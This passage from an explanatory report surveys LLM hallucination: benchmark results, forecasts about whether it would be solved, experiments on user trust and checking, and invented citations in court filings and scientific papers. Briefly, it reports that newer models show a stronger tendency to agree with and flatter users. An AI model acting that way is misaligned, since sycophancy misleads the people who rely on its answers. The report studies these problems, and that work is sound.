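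OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one hallucination test, which again uses conversations that users had flagged for errors. It warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. The 4.2% probably comes from this test. If so, Astra makes mistakes in fewer than 4.2% of everyday responses, though nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many fewer.

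### Invented references and invented days

Invented references, perhaps the best-known fault of early chatbots, have almost disappeared from the newest models. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague found this by testing 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. They used the original prompts for 50 widely cited behaviours of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") that nearly half of the behaviours had practically vanished from new models, after about 16 months on average.

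Two years after publication, about 60% of the 50 faults were still noticeable in new models. Three had become stronger, including the tendency to agree with the user. These faults are not a random sample. Researchers tend to publish striking failures, and developers then know what to correct, so obscure faults may last longer.

The result applies only to the newest models. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that between 10.2% and 98.4% of references were bibliographically accurate, depending on the model. Among developers with models of several sizes, the smallest model did worst. A hospital that chose a small model to save money could therefore often get inaccurate references, which users of the best models rarely see. The study also notes that reference errors are common in peer-reviewed papers, so the best model's 98.4% may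 compare well with the accuracy of human authors.

At the other extreme, *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) reports no improvement. The study checked AI-written diary entries about days in a real person's life against records of what had happened. The original entries dated from 2025. The study then had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 write new entries for the same 60 days, giving them a template, some example entries and one quotation from each day. Both models failed the check on every day.

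The task was nearly impossible because the models had almost no information about the days, and a better memory would not have helped. They could only have asked for the facts or declined, but the instructions encouraged them to write a finished entry. The test is therefore useful for studying what happens when a request requires details that nobody has supplied, though it is a poor measure of how accurate models are.

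### Easy questions, right every time

A model can score well on average and still be unreliable. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of reliability called Humanity's First Exam, which repeatedly asks easy questions in arithmetic, reading and logic. A model gets credit for a group of questions only if it is right on every attempt. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got credit for 92.4% of the groups. When one success was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%.

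The models could therefore answer nearly all of the questions, but not dependably. Astra's error rate per answer may be well below 7.6%. For example, a model with a 99.2% chance of being right on each independent attempt would get ten in a row right only about 92% of the time, even though its error rate per answer is under 1%. Many of the models' errors are slips in reasoning, which some researchers would not call hallucinations.

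### Four meanings of "solved"

The strictest meaning is that models make no errors. No general-purpose model met that standard by the end of 2025, and none meets it in December 2026, when even the best model still makes errors on the easiest test above.

A more modest standard is that models make fewer errors than a careful person. Whether they meet it depends on what the person is allowed to do. Hardly anyone could match Fable 5.2's 79% on questions across 42 topics, but a careful person would reply "I don't know" to most of them and give very few false answers. Models probably match people at formatting references, and the Vals AI test suggests that they match lawyers in overall quality on some research questions. But we won't know whether models meet this standard until someone counts false statements by both sides under the same conditions, across a range of tasks.

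On everyday questions, the best models now make almost too few errors to matter. Astra gets far fewer facts wrong than its predecessor did, and a wrong date in an answer about a film does little harm. But people also use chatbots for medical and legal questions, where errors can do more harm. Error rates on HalluHard were far too high for such uses, and no comparable result shows that the newest models' rates are low enough.

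The remaining standard, no confident errors, would allow a model to be wrong if it signalled its doubt. Carbon comes closest but still falls short, with confident errors on about one question in twenty on a very hard test. Fable 5.2 is wrong on about one in eight. Carbon's developers have nevertheless shown that a model can be both knowledgeable and cautious.

### The optimists' forecasts

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Result at the deadline |
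|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A "much, much better place" | December 2024 to June 2025 | True for facts a chatbot could look up, doubtful otherwise |
| Altman | People will no longer talk about it | December 2024 to June 2025 | False |
| Habib | A solution within a year | April 2025 | False |
| Suleyman | Largely eliminated | By 2025, later October 2025 | False |
| Gates | Models can learn to tell fact from fiction | None | No test possible, though the trend supports him |

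Altman's more modest forecast arguably came true. By spring 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o Search Preview could answer 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly with web search, far more than chatbots could in June 2023. The record without search was worse, since o3 had twice o1's error rate shortly before his deadline. His other forecast clearly failed, because the rise in o3's errors was itself news.

Habib's year ended in the same month OpenAI released o3. No system available then met any of the four standards in all cases. But he had the right idea about how progress might come. He thought models already had a usable signal of their own uncertainty, and the more cautious models of 2026 show that developers can make good use of one.

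Suleyman's forecast that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated" clearly failed. In October 2023 he had allowed two more years. A month after that deadline, in November 2025, only four of the 40 models on AA-Omniscience had a positive net score, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, answered about 40% of the questions wrongly. A year later, "largely eliminated" would be a fair description of invented references in the newest models, but not of errors on specialist questions, and it is still unclear when, or whether, it will be.

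### The sceptics' forecasts

Bender's statement that the problem "isn't fixable" is true so far if fixing it means eliminating all errors, but it is much less convincing by the other standards. Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell from 40% for the leading model of November 2025 to 12% for the leading model of December 2026, on harder questions and without search. If the problem were simply a mismatch between predicting words and answering questions, one wouldn't expect it to shrink that much in models that still predict words.

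Her more specific prediction, that the remaining errors would mostly concern obscure subjects, has held up well. The gap between LongFact and HalluHard fits it closely. Humanity's First Exam is a partial exception, since its questions concern well-known subjects.

Marcus was right that GPT-5 didn't solve hallucination. His view that scale would not be enough also mostly holds up. The Decoder reports that larger models had higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience but not consistently lower hallucination rates, which means they weren't necessarily better at declining to answer when they didn't know. But the progress since GPT-5 has not required the hybrid systems he recommends, because AA-Omniscience gives models no database to consult.

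Daniela Amodei predicted that models would be wrong at some rate, and they are, though this was the safest of the predictions. Her brother Dario later suggested that models hallucinate less than people, which is still untested in general for the reasons given above.

### What prediction markets expected

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions, and the market price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. One of its markets, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, opened with a link to a Fortune article and Bender's remark. The price was once about 33% but had dropped to 8% by November 2025.

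Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* stood at 40% in February 2026. That is hard to interpret, because the traders had to guess what the market's creator would accept as well as how good the models would be. The creator has stated several rules:

- The whole product counts, including web search and citations, not only the language model.
- A credible report that a model hallucinates at least 95% less often could be enough for "yes". An earlier suggestion was 99% less often than GPT-4.
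- Accurate expressions of doubt count in a model's favour, but hedging everything doesn't.
- If the creator can copy a prompt from somewhere and make the model hallucinate, the answer is "no".

The last rule could contradict the others. A model that hallucinated 95% less often than GPT-4 would still fail on some prompts, and people would soon share them. A "yes" by 2028 is therefore very unlikely under the last rule but quite possible under the 95% rule.

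One trader proposed a more precise test, in which a model must get under about 3% of SimpleQA questions wrong and attempt more than half. Carbon is already near that level without search on AA-Omniscience, a different set of hard questions. The February price also came before most of the year's progress. If the creator applies the more lenient rules, 40% now looks too low.

### Whether the forecasts were reasonable when made

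Whether a forecast came true is a separate question from whether the evidence supported it. Altman had good grounds in June 2023 to expect much better results within two years, because GPT-4 had just made a large gain over GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's factual tests and retrieval was an obvious next step. He had no comparable evidence that people would stop talking about the problem. Even at a very low error rate, hundreds of millions of conversations would include many errors, some embarrassing enough to reach the press.

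Suleyman's forecast was weaker from the start, because research on rare facts and popular myths had already shown the limits of scaling by the time he made it. Later results partly support him, since bigger models do store more facts, but that is not what he predicted.

The GPT-4 report contained evidence for the signal Habib described, but none to support his one-year deadline for turning that signal into a chatbot that declines to answer when it should.

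The sceptics correctly doubted that anyone would eliminate hallucination by 2025, and the evidence available in 2023 justified that doubt. But some of them claimed more than their reasons supported. The evidence did not show that errors would stay common, because neither the nature of next-word prediction nor the theorems about it set an error rate for finished chatbots. Anyone who concluded from Bender's argument that accuracy would barely improve would have made a worse forecast than Altman's first one.

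## Whether users notice errors and adjust their trust

A false answer usually does more harm if the user believes it. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experiments have found that users sometimes trust too little, but mostly trust too much. In two studies of medical questions, people who saw an AI system's unhedged answers accepted between half and two-thirds of the wrong ones and rejected between 12% and 18% of the right ones.

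*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) calls these mistakes "overtrust" and "undertrust", and uses "calibrated trust" for trust that matches how well a system performs. Matching on average isn't enough. Like a model's confidence, a person's trust also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 out of 1,000 answers right, and a user accepts 90% of its answers at random. Her overall trust matches the chatbot's accuracy, but she accepts about 90 of the 100 wrong answers and rejects about 90 of the 900 right ones.

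### What people say about trust and checking

Most users know that chatbots make things up. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online between December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% had noticed one themselves. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. In the previous 30 days, 81% had received at least one answer they recognised as inaccurate, though a third of those said this happened rarely. Respondents rated AI answers 3.1 out of 5 for trustworthiness on average, and 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

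Reports of how often people check vary enormously:

| Survey | Respondents | Reported checking |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 1,000 US users | 1% always, 95% sometimes, 4% never |
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 users, mostly German and Swiss | 38% always, 51% depending on the situation, 11% never |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne, 2025 | Employees in many countries | 66% rely on output without checking it |
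| EY, 2025 | AI users | Fewer than a third check regularly |

Ryser and colleagues cite the figures in the last two rows. Differences in wording and recruitment probably explain much of the variation. Warren and colleagues asked about seven specific steps, such as searching online or consulting an expert, while Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through a university, LinkedIn and email. The KPMG figure doesn't show how often each employee skips the check.

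Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations make people's trust depend on the situation rather than causing blanket mistrust. A quarter of their participants said they checked more carefully when a mistake would matter more. One participant trusted an answer completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. Higher stakes justify more checking, though they don't make an answer less accurate. Expertise matters too, since some participants trusted chatbots least on subjects they knew nothing about.

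However, participants' answers may not match what they do. Some said they always checked a chatbot's output but also admitted relying on its summaries uncritically.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Research suggests that people's confidence in their own judgement is misplaced. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people each read 40 answers, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, without looking anything up. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to the answers.

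The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did no better. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey.

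The models got only 50% to 63% of these hard questions right. Warren and colleagues tested simpler requests on a much larger sample. In June 2025, they had 5,151 Americans who use AI each look at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong versions advised watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and gave a starting dose five times too high.

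Participants rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, a very small difference (0.16 standard deviations). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person who saw a right answer would rate it higher than a random person who saw a wrong one only about 55% of the time. People were more sceptical of the medical answers, including the correct dose. Among participants who also saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic, although readers needed only school physics to spot the error about the block.

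People may have a faint sense that something is wrong. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated the accuracy of answers with minor hallucinations, major hallucinations or none. They were most confident in their ratings when the answer was accurate and least confident when it contained minor hallucinations. Participants who saw web search results were more confident about accurate answers than those who saw none.

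### Longer explanations

Explanations might help users notice wrong answers by exposing bad reasoning. In a further experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

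Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which ones were right (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) cite earlier research on AI systems that similarly found that the mere presence of an explanation often raised trust, whether or not that trust was warranted.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write such convincing explanations. Human raters tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so training on those preferences may encourage such answers. A model also writes its explanation after its answer, and the most likely continuation is text that supports that answer. They did not test either suggestion in their experiment.

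The model's wording of its confidence was more useful. To simulate a chatbot that expresses doubt accurately, the researchers selected the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, as people who doubt an answer still need some way to find the right one. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

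### What "I'm not sure, but" does

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hedges. In September 2023, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers based on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the researchers chose these answers so that exactly half were wrong. For some groups, half of the answers began with a hedge.

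| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Half began like "It's not clear, but" | 78% | 68% |
| Half began like "I'm not sure, but" | 75% | 73% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference compared with unhedged answers. Participants in that group were right on 52% of the questions where the AI gave a hedged wrong answer and 44% of those where it gave an unhedged one. Hedging right answers lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92% to 89%. The hedge probably helped partly by encouraging people to investigate. They reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

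This is encouraging because the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. Yona and colleagues propose hedges that match the model's actual uncertainty, and these might work better. But first-person hedges also reduced willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, which gives developers a reason to avoid them.

People who saw no AI answers did best, but that result depends on how often the AI was wrong. When the AI gave a correct, unhedged answer, people were right 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without AI on the same questions. When its unhedged answer was wrong, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 64.7% without AI. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, access to it would start to help once it got about 75% of such questions right.

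Small differences in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference between clear doubt and clear confidence is far too large to be chance. Steyvers and colleagues note that the task was a simulation without real model output.

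### Confidence scores and coloured words

Developers could display a model's confidence beside an answer instead of putting it into words. Warren and colleagues found that people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when they were marked as high confidence and 3.62 when they were marked as low confidence. The label influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right. The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to.

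More detailed displays can make matters worse. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, divided 192 people into four equal groups and gave them eight medical questions, again with half of the AI's answers wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The other three groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded by how uncertain the model was about them.

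The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened the AI's links for 32% of the questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group without uncertainty information. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately produced the scores with ordinary methods that often leave a model overconfident in its mistakes.

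### Whether people open the sources

Many chatbots now cite sources, which should make errors easier to catch, but a link can increase trust even if nobody opens it. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said links made it seem as if the AI had done research. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that an answer can also invoke an official report or expert opinion without giving the user any evidence to inspect.

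People open sources less often than they say. In the hedging experiment, Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on the AI's links for 31% to 35% of questions, depending on the group, but participants reported basing their answers on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions. Some may have exaggerated, and others may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source. One participant assumed that the AI was right if the title gave the same answer.

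In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded even fewer clicks. They asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers, but didn't mention sources. With every system, the students hovered over or clicked on sources less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the most activity, with students hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. The students were mostly very satisfied with the answers, even from systems with poor sources.

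Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but the low rates are striking because the students had been asked to judge accuracy. The 56% in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues is probably closer to an upper limit for ordinary use, because participants were paid to answer medical questions and saw links and a search box displayed prominently beside each answer.

### After a mistake

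People react strongly once they know an answer is wrong. Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot had been right and asked again how much they would trust it. Among those who had seen a sign of its confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 points if it was right. The gap between trust in right and wrong answers grew from less than a tenth of a standard deviation to nearly two standard deviations. Participants were willing to adjust their trust, but they couldn't tell when they should until they were told whether the answer was right.

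Experienced users seem less affected. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. Someone who has received hundreds of useful answers has more reason to overlook one mistake than someone who has seen a single answer from an unfamiliar chatbot. Some of the large losses came from the survey itself, which showed people an example of a hallucination. One person who had often used ChatGPT to summarise texts wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust".

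Trust may also fall for the wrong reason. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) studied people who used chatbots for help with computer security settings, including one that gave bad advice. Participants lost trust when the directions didn't match what they saw on the screen. One participant received correct directions along with bad advice about a firewall, but stopped trusting the chatbot completely when the directions failed because they had opened the wrong application. Others had built up enough trust to excuse bad advice. An unsafe setting is harder to notice than a missing button because it may cause no visible problem for months.

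A chatbot can limit the loss of trust by correcting itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), self-correction was the only form of correction that didn't damage the chatbot's credibility. When a webpage or another chatbot made the correction, people learned that the first chatbot had been wrong but saw no sign that it had changed. Some participants' trust remained slightly lower even after a self-correction. Others took the correction as evidence that the chatbot would be more reliable in future, though one corrected mistake is weak evidence of that.

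### How fewer errors can mean less checking

If people check less as chatbots improve, they may miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers from an older model and 1,000 from a newer one:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| Share of errors that users catch | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 5 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 45 |

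The newer model makes half as many errors, but users believe a larger number of them. If users had caught 20% of the newer model's errors, they would have believed 40, the same number as with the older model.

This outcome is only possible for users who were already careful. If they caught no more than half of the older model's errors, halving the number of errors could not let more through, even if they stopped checking. People in the two medical experiments caught about a third of the wrong answers in one and about half in the other, so the danger is greater for careful professionals. If the older model makes 100 errors and an editor catches 90% of them, she lets 10 through. If the newer model makes 50 and she catches only 70%, she lets 15 through.

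Large improvements are also harder to cancel out by checking less. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra's error rate is about a third of its predecessor's. Users who stopped checking its answers entirely would miss more errors than before only if they had been catching more than about two-thirds of the older model's errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose each minute of checking halves the chance of missing an error, and a worker stops once only 1% of answers would still contain an unnoticed error. She checks each answer for three minutes if the error rate is 8%, two minutes if it is 4%, and one minute if it is 2%. In each case, 1% of the answers that reach her readers are wrong, so a more accurate generative model saves her time without reducing those errors. Further improvements reduce them only once the error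 rate falls below 1%, when she no longer checks at all.

This worker judges the error rate correctly. In the model, more errors get through only if people believe the system is better than it is, like the users in the table who caught 10% instead of 20%. The share that gets through also stops being constant if the chance of finding an error changes as someone keeps looking. *Counting the Bandages* tests some of the predictions on AI reviewers, including that too much trust makes work faster and worse. Such a test can control the error rate precisely, but people may behave differently from AI reviewers.

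*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how people supervise AI agents and found that repeated success made further checking seem less worthwhile. One participant described checking a few functions in a program an agent had written and continuing without reading the rest. Others were in a hurry or had decided that the task wasn't important enough to check. The participants' accounts don't show how many errors they missed or whether the time they saved was worth it.

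*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. If this applies to chatbots, the medical experiments may overstate how many errors people catch in everyday use, because half of the answers in those experiments were wrong.

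The amount of AI output also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The number of harmful approvals rises by 50%, even though the reviewers are no less careful with each application.

One way to avoid this is to make checking easier. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that providing sources and tests that make output easier to verify would reduce both the errors that get through and the total time spent, whereas greater accuracy alone would mainly save time. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also wanted easier checking. They preferred a quotation from the source beside each claim to a bare link, so they could see which part of the source the chatbot had used.

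## Invented cases, references and accusations, and who answers for them

Ordinary users rarely open a chatbot's sources, but courts, journals and government departments employ people to check what they receive. These people catch invented material, though often late, and sometimes only after an outsider points it out. Courts have an advantage because each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's filings, and a judge can punish whoever made them.

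### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to help oppose the airline Avianca's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, when Avianca's counsel and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

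UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls this the first high-profile case of a lawyer citing hallucinated law in a brief. Lower-profile cases came earlier. In May 2023, for example, an Australian court rejected fictitious authorities submitted by a self-represented man who may have used a chatbot.

### More than 2,300 cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A case qualifies if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. Charlotin also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out filings that no court commented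 on, so the true number of fake citations must be higher. In many of the cases, the court issued only a warning rather than a punishment.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. In most of the lawyers' cases, nobody had established which AI tool the lawyer used. ChatGPT was the most common among those named, but in between 30 and 40 cases the tool named was a product sold specifically to lawyers.

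Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases. Lawyers had to pay money in 158 of the 587, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, though these figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. Judges have been harsher when lawyers tried to hide the mistake. A US appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

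Fines are rarer for people without lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 such fines in the database by March 2026, the largest over $66,000. But Charlotin cautioned that hallucination is often only one of several reasons for a sanction, and that many of these people also file abusive lawsuits.

Britain has fewer recorded cases. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases by October. Some involve professional lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling. A senior crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer, according to a Guardian report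 quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

### Why cases multiplied while models improved

US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 by mid-October 2026. The best models became more accurate over the same period, but the number of recorded cases also depends on how many people draft filings with AI, how many citations they include, whether they check them, and whether a court notices the false ones.

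Suppose people draft 1,000 filings with AI in one year, 20% contain an invented citation, and courts notice a tenth of those. The database gains 20 cases. The next year, people draft 5,000 filings with AI, 8% contain an invented citation, and courts notice a fifth of those. The database gains 80 cases, even though the share of filings with an invented citation has fallen by more than half.

Many people also use free models, which have not improved steadily. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a filing with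 ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing a bad one at the lowest rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's rate.

The newer models also put more citations in each document and used less famous cases, which take longer to check. Opposing lawyers, clerks and judges do much of that checking. People who represent themselves often have no access to commercial legal databases, and some don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

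Charlotin's recent figures suggest that the problem may have begun to correct itself, although Liu and colleagues had concluded in June 2026 that it was not. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better models, which fits the Stanford finding that the newest models rarely invent references.

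Part of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contains only 117 from the fourth quarter so far, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. The third-quarter figure will probably rise too, though it would have to rise by almost 25% to match the first quarter's.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". For comparison, about 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025. But nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed, or how many filings involved AI at all, so the database can't provide an error rate.

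### Errors that a lookup misses

An invented case is the easiest kind of legal hallucination to catch. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that checks citations against more than 18 million in its collection. The tool can't determine whether a real case supports the argument, so someone has to read the case. It also can't detect bad strategy. In a test Hicks cites, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points in a brief that their client didn't need to give up.

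AI checkers have a similar weakness. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 reliably found nonexistent cases when it could search for them. It found 83% of the passages that misrepresented a ruling but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often omit official page numbers. If lookups become routine, fake cases may disappear from court papers while misrepresented ones remain.

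### Invented references in research

Scientific papers also go through checks, but reviewers concentrate on the argument and seldom look up every reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, found in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers and found the invented references in 53 of them. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers.

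Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, carried out a far larger audit, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They did not try to prove that any particular reference was invented. Their method works as follows:

1. Software extracts the title of each reference and searches for it in two large academic databases. It finds about 95% of them.
2. A language model removes entries that are probably not academic works, such as news articles, and cleans up the remaining titles for another search. About 1.5% of references are still unmatched.
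3. The software searches for those in Google Scholar.
4. The researchers compare the share still unmatched with the share from before chatbots were in wide use. They treat the increase as the share of invented references.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers, were invented. The share was 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts drafts in law and the social sciences. If the trend continued to December, the four collections in the study gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

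The comparison with earlier years removes ordinary mistakes from the estimate if they stayed equally common. The estimate would be too high if researchers began to cite more material that databases don't cover. However, invented references were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI use, which supports the view that chatbots caused most of the increase.

Moderators and editors removed few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't check reference lists systematically. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The real researchers named in invented references tended to be prolific and widely cited, so prominent scientists gained credit for papers they never wrote.

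An invented reference doesn't necessarily make a scientific paper's findings wrong, because many references only provide background. In a legal brief, the cited case is often the whole basis of the argument. Even in a paper, though, a reader who wants to follow up the claim won't be able to find the source.

### False alarms

Automated citation audits can be badly wrong. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter, a researcher in Turkey, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. He withdrew the figure in November. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), he found only 13 invented references among the 9,012 that he could check, or 0.14%.

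His original software had read the references from PDF files. Where the PDF lost a space, the software joined a reference's identification number to the words after it, and the combined string matched nothing. It also treated pieces of tables as references. None of the 939 citations it flagged was an invented reference. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, including three that contained nine of the 13 invented references.

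Most of the references that really were invented were hard to detect because they combined parts of genuine publications. One entry had the correct identification number of a well-known paper but listed invented authors and an altered title, so a program that checked only the number would have approved it.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper their software flagged by hand to rule out false alarms. The software flagged 2,950 of about 17,800 papers from language technology conferences, and they confirmed at least one invented reference in 295, a tenth of those flagged. A paper with only one suspicious reference had about a 5% chance of containing an invented one. With four or more, the chance was 77%. A conference that punished authors over a single automated flag would therefore be wrong about 95% of the time.

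Even with this stricter method, the number of papers confirmed to contain invented material rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.3% to 2.6% of the total.

### How an invented reference comes to look real

An author who finds a title in Google Scholar will usually assume that the paper exists. But Google Scholar also lists works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. An invented reference can therefore spread in this way:

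1. A chatbot invents a reference, and an author includes it in a paper without looking for the original.
2. Google Scholar reads the paper's reference list and creates an entry for the invented work.
3. Another author, or an AI research tool, finds the entry and copies it.
4. The invented work now has two citations, which makes it look more credible to the next person who searches for it.

Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a 2024 paper called "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from a major conference. No such paper exists, but at least two real papers cite it. A fake reference therefore doesn't prove that the person citing it used AI, since they may have copied it from a database in good faith.

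Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries in Google Scholar. Their audit probably misses the most cited ones, because it accepts a title as real if several papers appear to cite it. İlter considers it an open question how often invented references are copied. A language model trained on papers that cite an invented reference could also learn it as fact and repeat it consistently, so measuring the model's uncertainty wouldn't reveal the error.

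### Reports for governments

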